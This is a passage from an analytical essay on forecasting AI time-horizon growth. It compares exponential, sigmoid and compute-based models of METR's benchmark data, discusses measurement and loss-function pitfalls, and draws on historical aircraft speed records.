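That interval reflects noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models, but it holds only if the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty is about whether the trend will change and whether the results apply to ordinary work.

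There were already signs that growth was speeding up. The horizon of o3, released in April 2025, was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). A fit to models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. On SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was only about 70 days, although Kwa and colleagues think this benchmark's time estimates exaggerate the speed of growth.

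In an appendix to the paper, Kwa and colleagues report that a straight line in h and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. They decided against curves with more than two parameters, because they had only 11 frontier models and two parameters already explained at least 96% of the variation in ln h. They wrote of the logistic curve that, without evidence of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

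This is a point about identifiability, and it does not imply that a plateau is far away.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, five months before the last model in the data. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These figures only make sense if the horizons are measured in minutes, which makes the typical errors about 5 and 18 minutes.

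Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they are not offering a rigorous forecast. They measured the fit on the same AI models they used to estimate the curve, because there were too few to hold any back. They also say it is unfair to compare their error with METR's, since the two methods minimise different things. To explain how growth could look exponential and then stop, they add a model that multiplies one sigmoid for base models by another for reasoning.

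Ge and colleagues conclude that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear", but these are very different outcomes. They place progress from o1-preview in September 2024 onwards on the nearly straight part of their sigmoid. A logistic curve fitted to linear growth puts its inflection point near the present, so the method would give roughly the same inflection date, June 2025, if horizons were growing linearly and would never stop.

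Ge and colleagues also misdescribe METR's appendix, writing that METR estimated a sigmoid, found an inflection point far in the future, and ruled out an early plateau on that basis. The appendix they cite contains no such estimate. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, repeats the claim in its abstract.

The mistake does not affect Ge and colleagues' fit, but it makes the disagreement look larger than it is. They say that the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and METR says something close to this in its appendix. The two sides do differ over whether horizons had begun to level off by late 2025, and the answer depends heavily on how one measures a curve's error.

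### Minutes or logarithms

A loss function is the measure of error that a fitting method minimises. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised squared errors in its logarithm:

- Horizon: Σ(h − ĥ)²
- Logarithm: Σ(ln h − ln ĥ)²

Here ĥ is the horizon on the fitted curve. If the curve is 10% too high for every model, each model adds the same amount to the total when errors are measured in logarithms, but an amount proportional to h² when they are measured in minutes.

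The horizon of o3, at 110 minutes, is 3,300 times as long as GPT-2's. In a least-squares fit to horizons in minutes, the same percentage error therefore counts about 11 million times as much for o3 as for GPT-2. For o1, which was released four months before o3 and has a horizon of 39 minutes, it counts about an eighth as much as for o3. The newest few of the 15 models largely determine the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted.

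The gap between 27 and 340 is also less impressive than it looks. METR's curve has a total squared error of about 5,100 over the 15 models, and a single miss of 71 minutes could produce all of it. A curve fitted to logarithms can easily miss a recent model by that much, because on a log scale an error of 71 minutes on a two-hour horizon counts the same as a proportionally equal error of about a second on GPT-2.

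A fairer test would also fit an exponential to the minutes. The error of that fit would be at most 340, because METR's curve is an exponential and the new fit would be the best one. The error also could not be lower than that of the best logistic fit, because an exponential is the limiting case of a logistic curve as its ceiling goes to infinity. With the same loss function, the best sigmoid will therefore always fit the data used for fitting at least as well as the best exponential.

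A dispute between two forum users over the same kind of data shows how much the loss function matters. One of them compared an exponential with a hyperbola,

h = A/(t1 − t)^q

which becomes infinite at the finite date t1. With q = 2, the hyperbola's squared error was 0.21 and the exponential's was 1.29, and the user suggested that people should perhaps expect something like a singularity soon. But the code had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons.

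The second user refitted the exponential to the horizons, and its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also had the lower error when both curves were fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. The first user accepted the correction. Ge and colleagues compared their sigmoid with METR's exponential in the same mismatched way, but warned readers about the mismatch.

Logarithms are probably the better choice here because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. METR says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which is about 55 to 220 minutes for o3 and one to four seconds for GPT-2. Least squares in minutes gives the most weight to the models with the largest errors in minutes. The two curves' typical errors also differ by about 13 minutes, which is small compared with the uncertainty in a single recent horizon.

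METR's approach gives GPT-2 as much weight as o3, so if the pace of progress changed in 2024, the older models pull the fitted line away from the current trend. A forecaster could reasonably drop the early models or allow the slope to change. Either would emphasise recent data more transparently than a loss function that gives almost no weight to data from before late 2024.

### What later models did

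The sigmoid's ceiling is about twice its level at the inflection date. The longest horizon METR had measured for a model released by 6 June 2025 was o3's, at about 110 minutes. A curve that passes near this value in early June levels off at very roughly four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. METR was already quoting this figure around the end of 2025, but the February 2026 preprint does not include Opus 4.5. On its own, the result is weak evidence against the sigmoid, because its 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

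Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, about three times the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten uses the gap between the next model and the fitted curve as its main example of predicting a sigmoid too early.

The figure of 11 hours and 59 minutes already includes a correction. Until March 2026, METR fitted each model's success curve with a penalty on β, the parameter that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The penalty made the curves too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which exaggerated the horizon. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, far too little to bring Opus 4.6's horizon down to the sigmoid.

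METR also tested how far other reasonable choices would reduce the estimate for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |
| Both changes, and a small failure rate on easy tasks | 5 h 9 min |

Even the last figure is above four hours. METR warns against relying on the noise adjustment, which involves adding more noise to the task lengths, observing the effect, and extrapolating back to no noise. METR had also enlarged its task suite by then, from about 170 tasks to about 230, so the comparison with o3 is not exact. For Opus 4.6 alone, a sceptic could still defend the sigmoid by combining the lowest estimate with its error bars. But in May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and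 it becomes hard to attribute each new model's result to measurement error in the same direction.

METR's 207-day doubling time also gave too low a forecast. Ten months of growth at that rate would have raised o3's 110-minute time horizon to about five hours by February 2026. The sigmoid's forecast differed from this by only about an hour, and both were far below the standard estimate of 12 hours. The 143-day doubling time from the 2024 models gives about eight hours, which is closer.

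Growth continued well past the sigmoid's ceiling, which is evidence against the sigmoid but not evidence that the long-run exponential was accurate. Ge and colleagues had said that researchers should compare the forecasts as more data arrived. Their broader warning that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile remains reasonable, although the error in this case was forecasting too little growth.

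### Four curves that fit equally well

The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares several growth curves by fitting them to the same data with the same method, which avoids the mismatch above. It uses a Bayesian version of item response theory.

METR's method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In the reanalysis, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes people and a random amount specific to each task. The author fitted this model of difficulty together with a curve for how ability changes with release date, so the trend estimate includes the uncertainty in the individual horizons.

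Since difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length, ability that rises in a straight line over time means a horizon that grows exponentially. The post compares four shapes for ability:

- A straight line, which gives exponential growth in the horizon.
- A quadratic, which gives faster-than-exponential growth.
- A power law, which can be faster or slower than exponential.
- A saturating S-curve, which gives both ability and the horizon a ceiling.

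The author scored the four curves with a form of cross-validation that estimates how well each one predicts observations it was not fitted to. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the predicted probabilities of success were almost equally accurate. The author concludes that the curves fit the data equally well.

Their forecasts are very different. The table gives the average date, with a 95% interval, at which the 50% horizon reaches one month or 125 years of human work.

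| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The two unbounded curves reach a one-month time horizon only ten months apart, but they reach a 125-year horizon two and a half years apart. On the straight line, the doubling time is 4.3 months, so the 10.5 doublings between those horizons take almost four years. On the quadratic, they take about two years because each doubling is faster than the one before.

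The saturating curve fits the past as well as the others, but it almost never reaches even one month. The data cannot determine its ceiling, so one might expect the range of possible ceilings to extend far beyond a month. The low ceiling probably reflects both the priors (the assumptions made before seeing the data) and the tendency of fitted sigmoids to flatten soon after the last observation. The author does not report testing how the results depend on the priors.

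The post's author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, like the forum user's hyperbola. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data added almost nothing. Someone who saw only the estimate could mistake it for a finding.

If a forecaster gives all four curves equal weight, and they fit equally well, the chance that the horizon never reaches a month is roughly 25%. That estimate comes from the weights, and it would be close to zero if the forecaster gave the saturating curve no weight. METR's data provide little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

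The data provide stronger evidence about slowing within a single family of curves. When the author fitted the power law, the estimated exponent implied faster-than-exponential growth. This is evidence against a gradual slowdown that follows a power law in ability, but it is much weaker evidence about a sudden slowdown or damping that only becomes noticeable at longer horizons.

These results come mostly from the newer version of METR's data, which lacks the oldest AI models. A METR researcher replied that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit best over the whole period since 2019. The author then refitted all the curves to the combined data. The scores still differed by only about 3 points, but none of the smooth curves fit a visible kink in the trend very well. The author acknowledges that the intervals in the table are also too narrow, because the analysis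 treats the human completion times as exact.

### Errors in level and errors in shape

The reanalysis also led to a dispute about horizons at 80% success. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so the author distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a task picked at random. Very hard tasks lower the expected success rate of a random pick more than easy ones raise it.

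For the latest model, which a METR researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the author's 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for randomly chosen ones. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent models. He suspected the 5-minute figure was too low because the author had combined tasks with measured human completion times and tasks with only estimated times.

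These large disagreements about the present change a long exponential forecast relatively little. When ability is fitted with a straight line, the average date for a one-month horizon at 80% success is February 2029 for average tasks and October 2030 for random ones. An error of a factor of 20 in the horizon is a little over four doublings, or about a year and a half of growth at the current pace.

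The shape of the curve matters more. METR notes that changing one parameter in the AI Futures timelines model, which sets how strongly growth departs from an exponential, can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A serious argument for acceleration is that a system able to do every task a human expert can would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that reaches infinity must at some point grow faster than any exponential. But this argument depends on such a system arriving, and METR says it has little data on how much acceleration to expect.

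### How a finite test suite can create a plateau

More measurements would eventually show which of these curves fits better, if the tests could still measure the best models. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. If horizons double every 4.3 months, starting from 12 hours in February 2026, they would exceed the length of the longest task by about August.

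The fitted horizon can exceed the length of the longest task, because METR infers it from a curve that can extend beyond the tasks. When METR capped every task length at 8 hours as a test, some models still had horizons above 8 hours. But the estimates become much less reliable in this range. The horizons of Opus 4.6 at 50% and 80% success, about 12 hours and 70 minutes, imply a slope β of about 0.6. At that slope, doubling the horizon from 24 to 48 hours raises the expected success rate on 30-hour tasks only from 47% to 57%. With ten such tasks, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so the doubling could easily go undetected.

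Analysts who treat lower bounds as measurements can mistake this loss of precision for a plateau. Suppose three successive models have true horizons of 20, 40 and 80 hours, but a chart shows each at 16 hours because the suite cannot reliably measure anything longer. A sigmoid with a ceiling near 16 hours would fit the chart very well. Statisticians call such values censored, and a sound fit has to treat each one as "at least 16 hours".

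Better performance can even reduce the estimated horizon. When METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success in Opus 4.6's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted success curve can be much steeper, and it then crosses 50% at a shorter task length. If new models mainly became more reliable on short tasks, their measured horizons could stall or fall while their ability rose.

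Other errors push the estimates upwards and could hide a real slowdown. Most of the longest tasks have no human completion times (the statistician who replied to the reanalysis says around 5 out of 30 do), so researchers estimate their lengths. METR finds that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Researchers are more likely to have overestimated the tasks that appear longest, which exaggerates the best models' horizons. A METR researcher has pointed out that a systematic error in these lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

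A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in the current suite each take people about eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved one of them in every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. Even so, a change that a handful of tasks could produce is not enough to establish an inflection point.

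Success rates on tasks of a fixed length are a better way to check for a plateau, as long as models still fail many of those tasks and the failures are not due to faulty tests. If successive models stopped improving on four-hour tasks with sound tests while solving only 70% of them, progress on that kind of work would really have slowed. If they were solving nearly all of them, researchers would need to build longer tasks before fitting another curve.

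## Models of growth that slows without a ceiling

Success rates on fixed tasks can show that progress has slowed, but not why, and future progress depends on the cause. A forecaster who knows what drives growth can forecast those drivers and derive the growth curve from them. For AI time horizons, the most obvious driver is computing power.

### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the growth of METR's time horizon from the growth of compute. They start with two equations:

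h = F(AC)
dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ)·E^λ

Here h is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures the quality of the training algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. F converts their product, effective compute, into a horizon. In the second equation, E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and φ represents ideas getting harder to find as algorithms improve. Both λ and φ are positive.

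Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ/A^φ. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, this ratio settles at a constant, because whenever A falls behind, the ratio rises and A grows faster. E^λ and A^φ then grow equally fast, so A grows λ/φ times as fast as E.

Now let γ be the percentage increase in the horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. Effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of C and A. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of total research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, g. The growth rate of the horizon is then

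γ(1 + λ/φ)g

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that requires γ to have been constant too, which makes the horizon a power law in effective compute. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months, and the horizon keeps growing for as long as compute does.

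The historical trends can't test this conclusion, because compute growth never halved in those years. They show only the ratio between two growth rates, and any other input that grew steadily over the same period, such as the number of researchers, could explain the growth in horizons equally well. When Whitfill and colleagues add research staff to the model and let OpenAI's staff keep growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

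### A test on two model families

The model makes one prediction that researchers can test without waiting for a slowdown. Among models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the slope should be the same for every set of algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also used METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. One common slope explained 90.6% of the variation in log horizon within the groups, but the points levelled off at the top end.

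The levelling may come from how the developers trained the models. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size differed between them. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant among the models in METR's trend. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. With this change, the R² rose to 0.949, and the estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

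Some curvature remained, and a formula in which γ declines as compute grows raised the R² further, to 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive either way, because all 30 data points come from two families.

The curvature matters a great deal for the question of a ceiling. In their curved version, γ falls as a negative power of compute. If compute grows exponentially, the growth rate of the horizon then decays exponentially, and integrating it gives

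h = L·exp(−m·exp(−kt))

for some constants L, m and k. This is a Gompertz curve, so the horizon has a ceiling after all. The ceiling must lie above one week, because the forecast with this formula still reaches a one-week horizon, only seven years later than the simple trend does. A different curved formula, such as one in which ln h rises with the square root of ln C, has no ceiling and could probably fit the same 30 points about as well. The straight-line version gives growth without a ceiling because it assumes a power law at every scale.

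### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They kept the growth rate constant after 2030 and assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical pace. In this forecast, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

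A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies.

We can't judge this forecast by spending in 2026, because the projected slowdown starts about two years later. Higher spending now would bring the milestones forward a little, but the delay depends mostly on growth after 2028. The projections are also one company's plans, which it can revise.

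An example shows why the delay is longer for more distant milestones. Suppose the horizon is now one hour. The table gives its length in hours under four assumptions. The logistic curve has its inflection point at the present and initially grows as fast as the seven-month trend.

| Assumption | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.3 | 35 | 380 | 145,000 |
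| Growth rate halves after 2 years | 3.3 | 20 | 64 | 1,250 |
| Growth rate halves now | 1.8 | 5.9 | 20 | 380 |
| Logistic, inflection now | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the growth rate halves after two years, every later doubling takes 14 months instead of seven. The horizon then reaches a working month (167 hours) 2.3 years later than it would have at the original rate, and a working year (2,000 hours) 4.4 years later.

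After one year, the last two rows are almost equal. Someone with only that year's data would see that growth had slowed sharply but would have little basis for choosing between a ceiling of two hours and no ceiling. Five years later in the table, the two rows give 2 hours and 20 hours. Information about compute would help, because if compute growth had halved, that would explain the slowdown without any ceiling.

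### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and not on the amount of research labour. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates without more hardware. If that happened, a compute slowdown might not slow the horizon's growth at all.

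*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this possibility with compute and human labour held fixed. As AI progresses, it can do a larger share of research tasks and more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already handles. Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for each effect. If both returns are above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles AI's contribution on each measure, progress accelerates. If either return is below 1, it eventually slows growth.

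The estimated returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations that sampled from these uncertainties. In nearly all the others, growth slowed but did not stop. When the lower return r* is below 1, the level of technology A eventually follows

dA/dt ∝ A^p, with p = 1 − φ(1 − r*)

which is the generalized-growth model from the first section, though p can also be negative here.

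The 49% figure depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of about ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress accelerated, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments could slow progress, which is the central bottleneck in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Neither paper tests which bottleneck matters more.

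### Successive S-curves

Growth can also continue because new technologies take over from old ones. Ge and colleagues model this by multiplying sigmoids, one for each component technology. In the simplified version that they analyse mathematically, capability at time x is

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)···σ(x − kα)

The function f is the product of k components whose inflection points are α apart, where α is at least 2. Each component grows exponentially at a rate of 1 well before its inflection point and hardly grows well after it. Since the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, the growth rate of f is roughly the number of components that have not yet passed their inflection points.

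The growth rate therefore starts at k and drops by one each time a component saturates. With three components and an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time lengthens to six months, then to 12, and then growth stops. Ge and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on f that imply this pattern. Between the first and last inflection points, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), which is a downward-bending parabola on a logarithmic chart.

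Nothing in the theorem restores growth, because all k components are present from the beginning. That makes it a poor description of METR's data, in which growth sped up after 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data is different:

h = a·b(t)·(1 + c·r(t))

Here b and r are sigmoids for base models and reasoning, while a and c are constants. The term with r applies only to models trained to reason, starting with o1-preview in September 2024. The last factor is 1 before then, and afterwards it can speed up total growth even as the base component slows. In the fit, b has its inflection point in November 2024 and r has its inflection point in June 2026.

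The horizon reaches a ceiling only if new components stop arriving. Suppose each new component eventually multiplies the horizon by 32, which is five doublings. If a new component arrives every 35 months, the horizon doubles every seven months on average, and if one arrives every 70 months, it doubles every 14 months. The long-run curve could therefore be an exponential, a slower exponential or a sigmoid, depending on how often new components arrive, even though every component has a ceiling.

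Ge and colleagues interpret METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep arriving. They consider this a sensible extrapolation from the past decade but not a safe one. Their own model is built on the opposite assumption, since it has two components and allows no third. The horizons up to November 2025 contain no direct information about which assumption is correct.

### Aircraft speed records

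Aircraft speed records span several generations of technology, so they can be used to test how well people forecast the change from one generation to the next. From 1923 to 1934 the official record rose by about 16 mph a year. Progress then slowed to about 6 mph a year, and the record reached 469 mph in 1939. A sigmoid fitted at that point would have had a ceiling not far above 469 mph. In 1945 a jet set the first official postwar record, at 606 mph.

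Jets later also changed the slope of the trend. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which relies on an unverified public list, the record grew by an average of 16 mph a year until just before the British Fairey Delta 2 flew at 1,132 mph in 1956. From then until 1965, it grew by an average of 129 mph a year, or about 100 mph a year if the Fairey Delta 2's own jump is excluded. AI Impacts counts that jump as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate.

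Growth then fell to about 11 mph a year. In 1976 the American SR-71 set a record of 2,193 mph, which still stands.

Sunday Magazine's *325 Miles an Hour by Air Predicted* recalls a 1923 New York Times Magazine article, published when the air speed record was 236 mph. Some experts put the maximum for the aircraft types of the day at 325 mph, and a British seaplane exceeded that six years later. The seaplane still had a propeller, but whether it refuted the forecast depends on what counts as the same type of aircraft.

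The 1941 article *620 Miles Per Hour* calculates that a fighter with a 1,000-horsepower engine would fly at 350 mph, and that doubling the power would raise this to 440 mph and tripling it to 500 mph. These figures closely follow a power law with no ceiling, in which speed rises with the cube root of power. But ten times the power gives only 620 mph in the article, whereas the cube-root rule gives about 750 mph. A shortfall is expected because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound.

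This forecast was right about the accepted type of aeroplane, since the official record for a piston-engined aircraft is still only about 532 mph. But it would have failed almost immediately as a forecast of how fast people would fly. A German rocket plane secretly reached 624 mph in October 1941, and a jet officially passed 620 mph in 1947. The article's readers could not have known about the rocket plane, so their forecasts would have left out a successor that already existed.

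By the 1950s, forecasters had gone from usually underestimating future aircraft speeds to usually overestimating them. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* describes good reasons in 1956 to expect speeds to keep rising. The US Air Force had ordered the X-15, a research plane meant to exceed six times the speed of sound, and a fighter designed to reach 3.7 times was in development. The speeds of practical aircraft instead levelled off at around three times the speed of sound.

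The X-15 flew faster, reaching 4,519 mph in 1967, but a bomber carried it into the air, so it doesn't count towards the record for aircraft that take off under their own power. That record has not risen since 1976, partly because of a lack of demand for anything faster.

Astral Codex Ten argues that a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of the last technology, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a successor. The claim about the engineer is plausible, given how well the 1941 calculation held up. The economist's prediction would have been harder than it sounds in hindsight, because in 1956 governments were already paying for the next generation. The physical limits of an existing technology seem easier to forecast than whether something will replace it.

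### Testing for a change of slope

A forecaster can at least check whether a trend has recently changed pace. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated on four measures: its Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series, including a single straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that steepen over time. The researchers backtested each curve repeatedly, adding one observation to the fitted data each time. They decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data ended.

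On three of the four measures, progress had sped up relative to a single line through the data since 2023. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

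WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and one straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three faster series are mostly about programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

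These results are good evidence of acceleration but provide little evidence about a ceiling, because none of the eight curves was a sigmoid. Only the bent line and the separate lines could have shown a slowdown. The split by model type also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn the second line, because the first reasoning model came out that September.

The acceleration is also a problem for a strict link between horizons and research compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, shortening the doubling time from 207 to 143 days requires compute to grow about 1.45 times as fast. Epoch AI points to other changes from the same months, including more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. The research total excludes compute used to answer customers, so part of the speed-up may have come from an input that the forecast leaves out.

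### The scale on which growth slows

Whether a trend has changed slope can depend on the scale used to measure it. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Capabilities Index, on which progress looks like a shallow straight line, with the time horizon, on which it looks exponential. The time horizon rose by about seven hours, from just under five, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, that step would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

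Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives chess as another example. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress can also be correctly described as exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Converting a quantity that grows without limit to a percentage can create a ceiling, but taking its logarithm can't, because the logarithm also grows without limit. Ord compares the average time a system works before making a mistake with its percentage of correct answers. Suppose the average time starts at one hour and doubles every year, and mistakes are equally likely at any moment. The chance of working for an hour without a mistake rises from 37% to 61%, 78%, 88%, 94% and 97% over five years. The yearly gains shrink towards zero even though the average time between mistakes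 keeps doubling.

The choice of measure also affects comparisons between developers. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask whether models built on a small fixed budget will catch up with the frontier as spending on compute grows. The gap shrinks on validation loss, which measures prediction errors on new text, but grows forever on other measures.

### Limits on level, slope and growth rate

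An S-curve's ceiling may be too distant to affect a forecast. Ord accepts that an exponential often turns out to be the start of a larger S-curve, and he expects the same of any faster-than-exponential growth. But the ceiling may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. A logistic curve with a ceiling a million times the current level takes about 20 of its initial doubling times to reach its inflection point, which is more than 11 years if the initial doubling time is seven months.

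There may also be several ceilings. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits of computation, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. A lack of suitable training data could stop progress even earlier. As with piston engines, reaching one of these limits would end growth only if nothing replaced the technology.

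A limit on the level of a quantity gives it a ceiling. Ord points out that a limit on its slope would turn the curve into a straight line, and a limit on its percentage growth rate would turn it into an exponential. A quantity can therefore reach a hard limit on its slope or percentage growth rate and still grow indefinitely.

He thinks the growth rate is especially likely to have a limit if AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. He calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. Automation could shorten it, but probably not to zero, since designing and training a model or building a new kind of chip takes some minimum time. Once the generation time stops falling, growth approaches a straight line if each round adds a fixed amount of ability, or an exponential if each round multiplies ability by a fixed factor.

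Ord describes a plausible sequence that starts with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth accelerates as the generation time falls, then settles into a faster exponential, and only later flattens towards a ceiling. A forecaster could easily mistake the end of this acceleration for the inflection point of a sigmoid, although growth would then be faster than ever.

Ord also warns against treating economists' growth models as evidence that no ceiling exists. In these models, returns to research diminish according to a power law, so they can shrink forever without reaching zero. He attributes this to the choice of a simple formula, and slightly more flexible equations can easily produce a ceiling. The same objection applies to the main forecast by Whitfill and colleagues and to the simulations in which Tadepalli finds slowing growth. Ruling out a ceiling would require knowing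 how returns behave at levels that AI has not yet reached.

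## What to assume when the mechanism is unknown

When neither the data nor a model of the process settles how growth will continue, the forecaster needs a default assumption. One possible default is that growth will saturate. Growth uses up energy, materials, customers or untapped efficiency, all of which are finite, so a pure exponential must fail in the long run. On this view, a forecast without a ceiling is incomplete, and the omission doesn't protect the people who rely on it, since an investor who never considered a crash loses as much as one who wrongly ruled it out.

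### Eventual limits

It is hard to dispute that growth eventually slows for anything that needs physical resources, but this doesn't establish when. If a forecaster places a quantity at the midpoint of a sigmoid when it is still far below its ceiling, the forecast for next year will be badly wrong even though the long-run shape is right. The solar and fertility projections that kept flattening too early were errors of this kind.

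Limits matter more in longer forecasts because exponential growth soon reaches very large values. With a doubling time of seven months, a billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, or 17.5 years. Anyone who extends such a trend for several decades has to explain where the resources would come from. A forecaster looking two years ahead can often ignore the limit, unless there is evidence that it is close.

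Saturation is a much better default for bounded quantities. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises exponential curves that the management professor Ethan Mollick drew through four sets of benchmark scores. One benchmark, GDPval, measures how often AI models match or beat human experts on professional tasks. Mollick's curve for it stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. The post is right that an exponential shouldn't be the default for percentages. But this evidence doesn't support the broader claim in its title, since scores flatten near 100% even when ability rises steadily.

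### Expecting a trend to last as long again

In the Astral Codex Ten post, published in May 2026, Scott Alexander proposes a different default, the Lindy rule. He thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process, but if a trend is a complete mystery, he would expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so he expects about seven more years of it, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

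The 22% follows from an argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Suppose someone comes across a process at a random moment in its life. The share of its total duration that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The remaining time is at least Y times the present age whenever that share is at most 1/(1 + Y), so

P(remaining time ≥ Y × age) = 1/(1 + Y)

which is the formula in Gott (1993). For a trend that is seven years old, lasting two more years means Y = 2/7, and the probability is 7/9. The chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22%.

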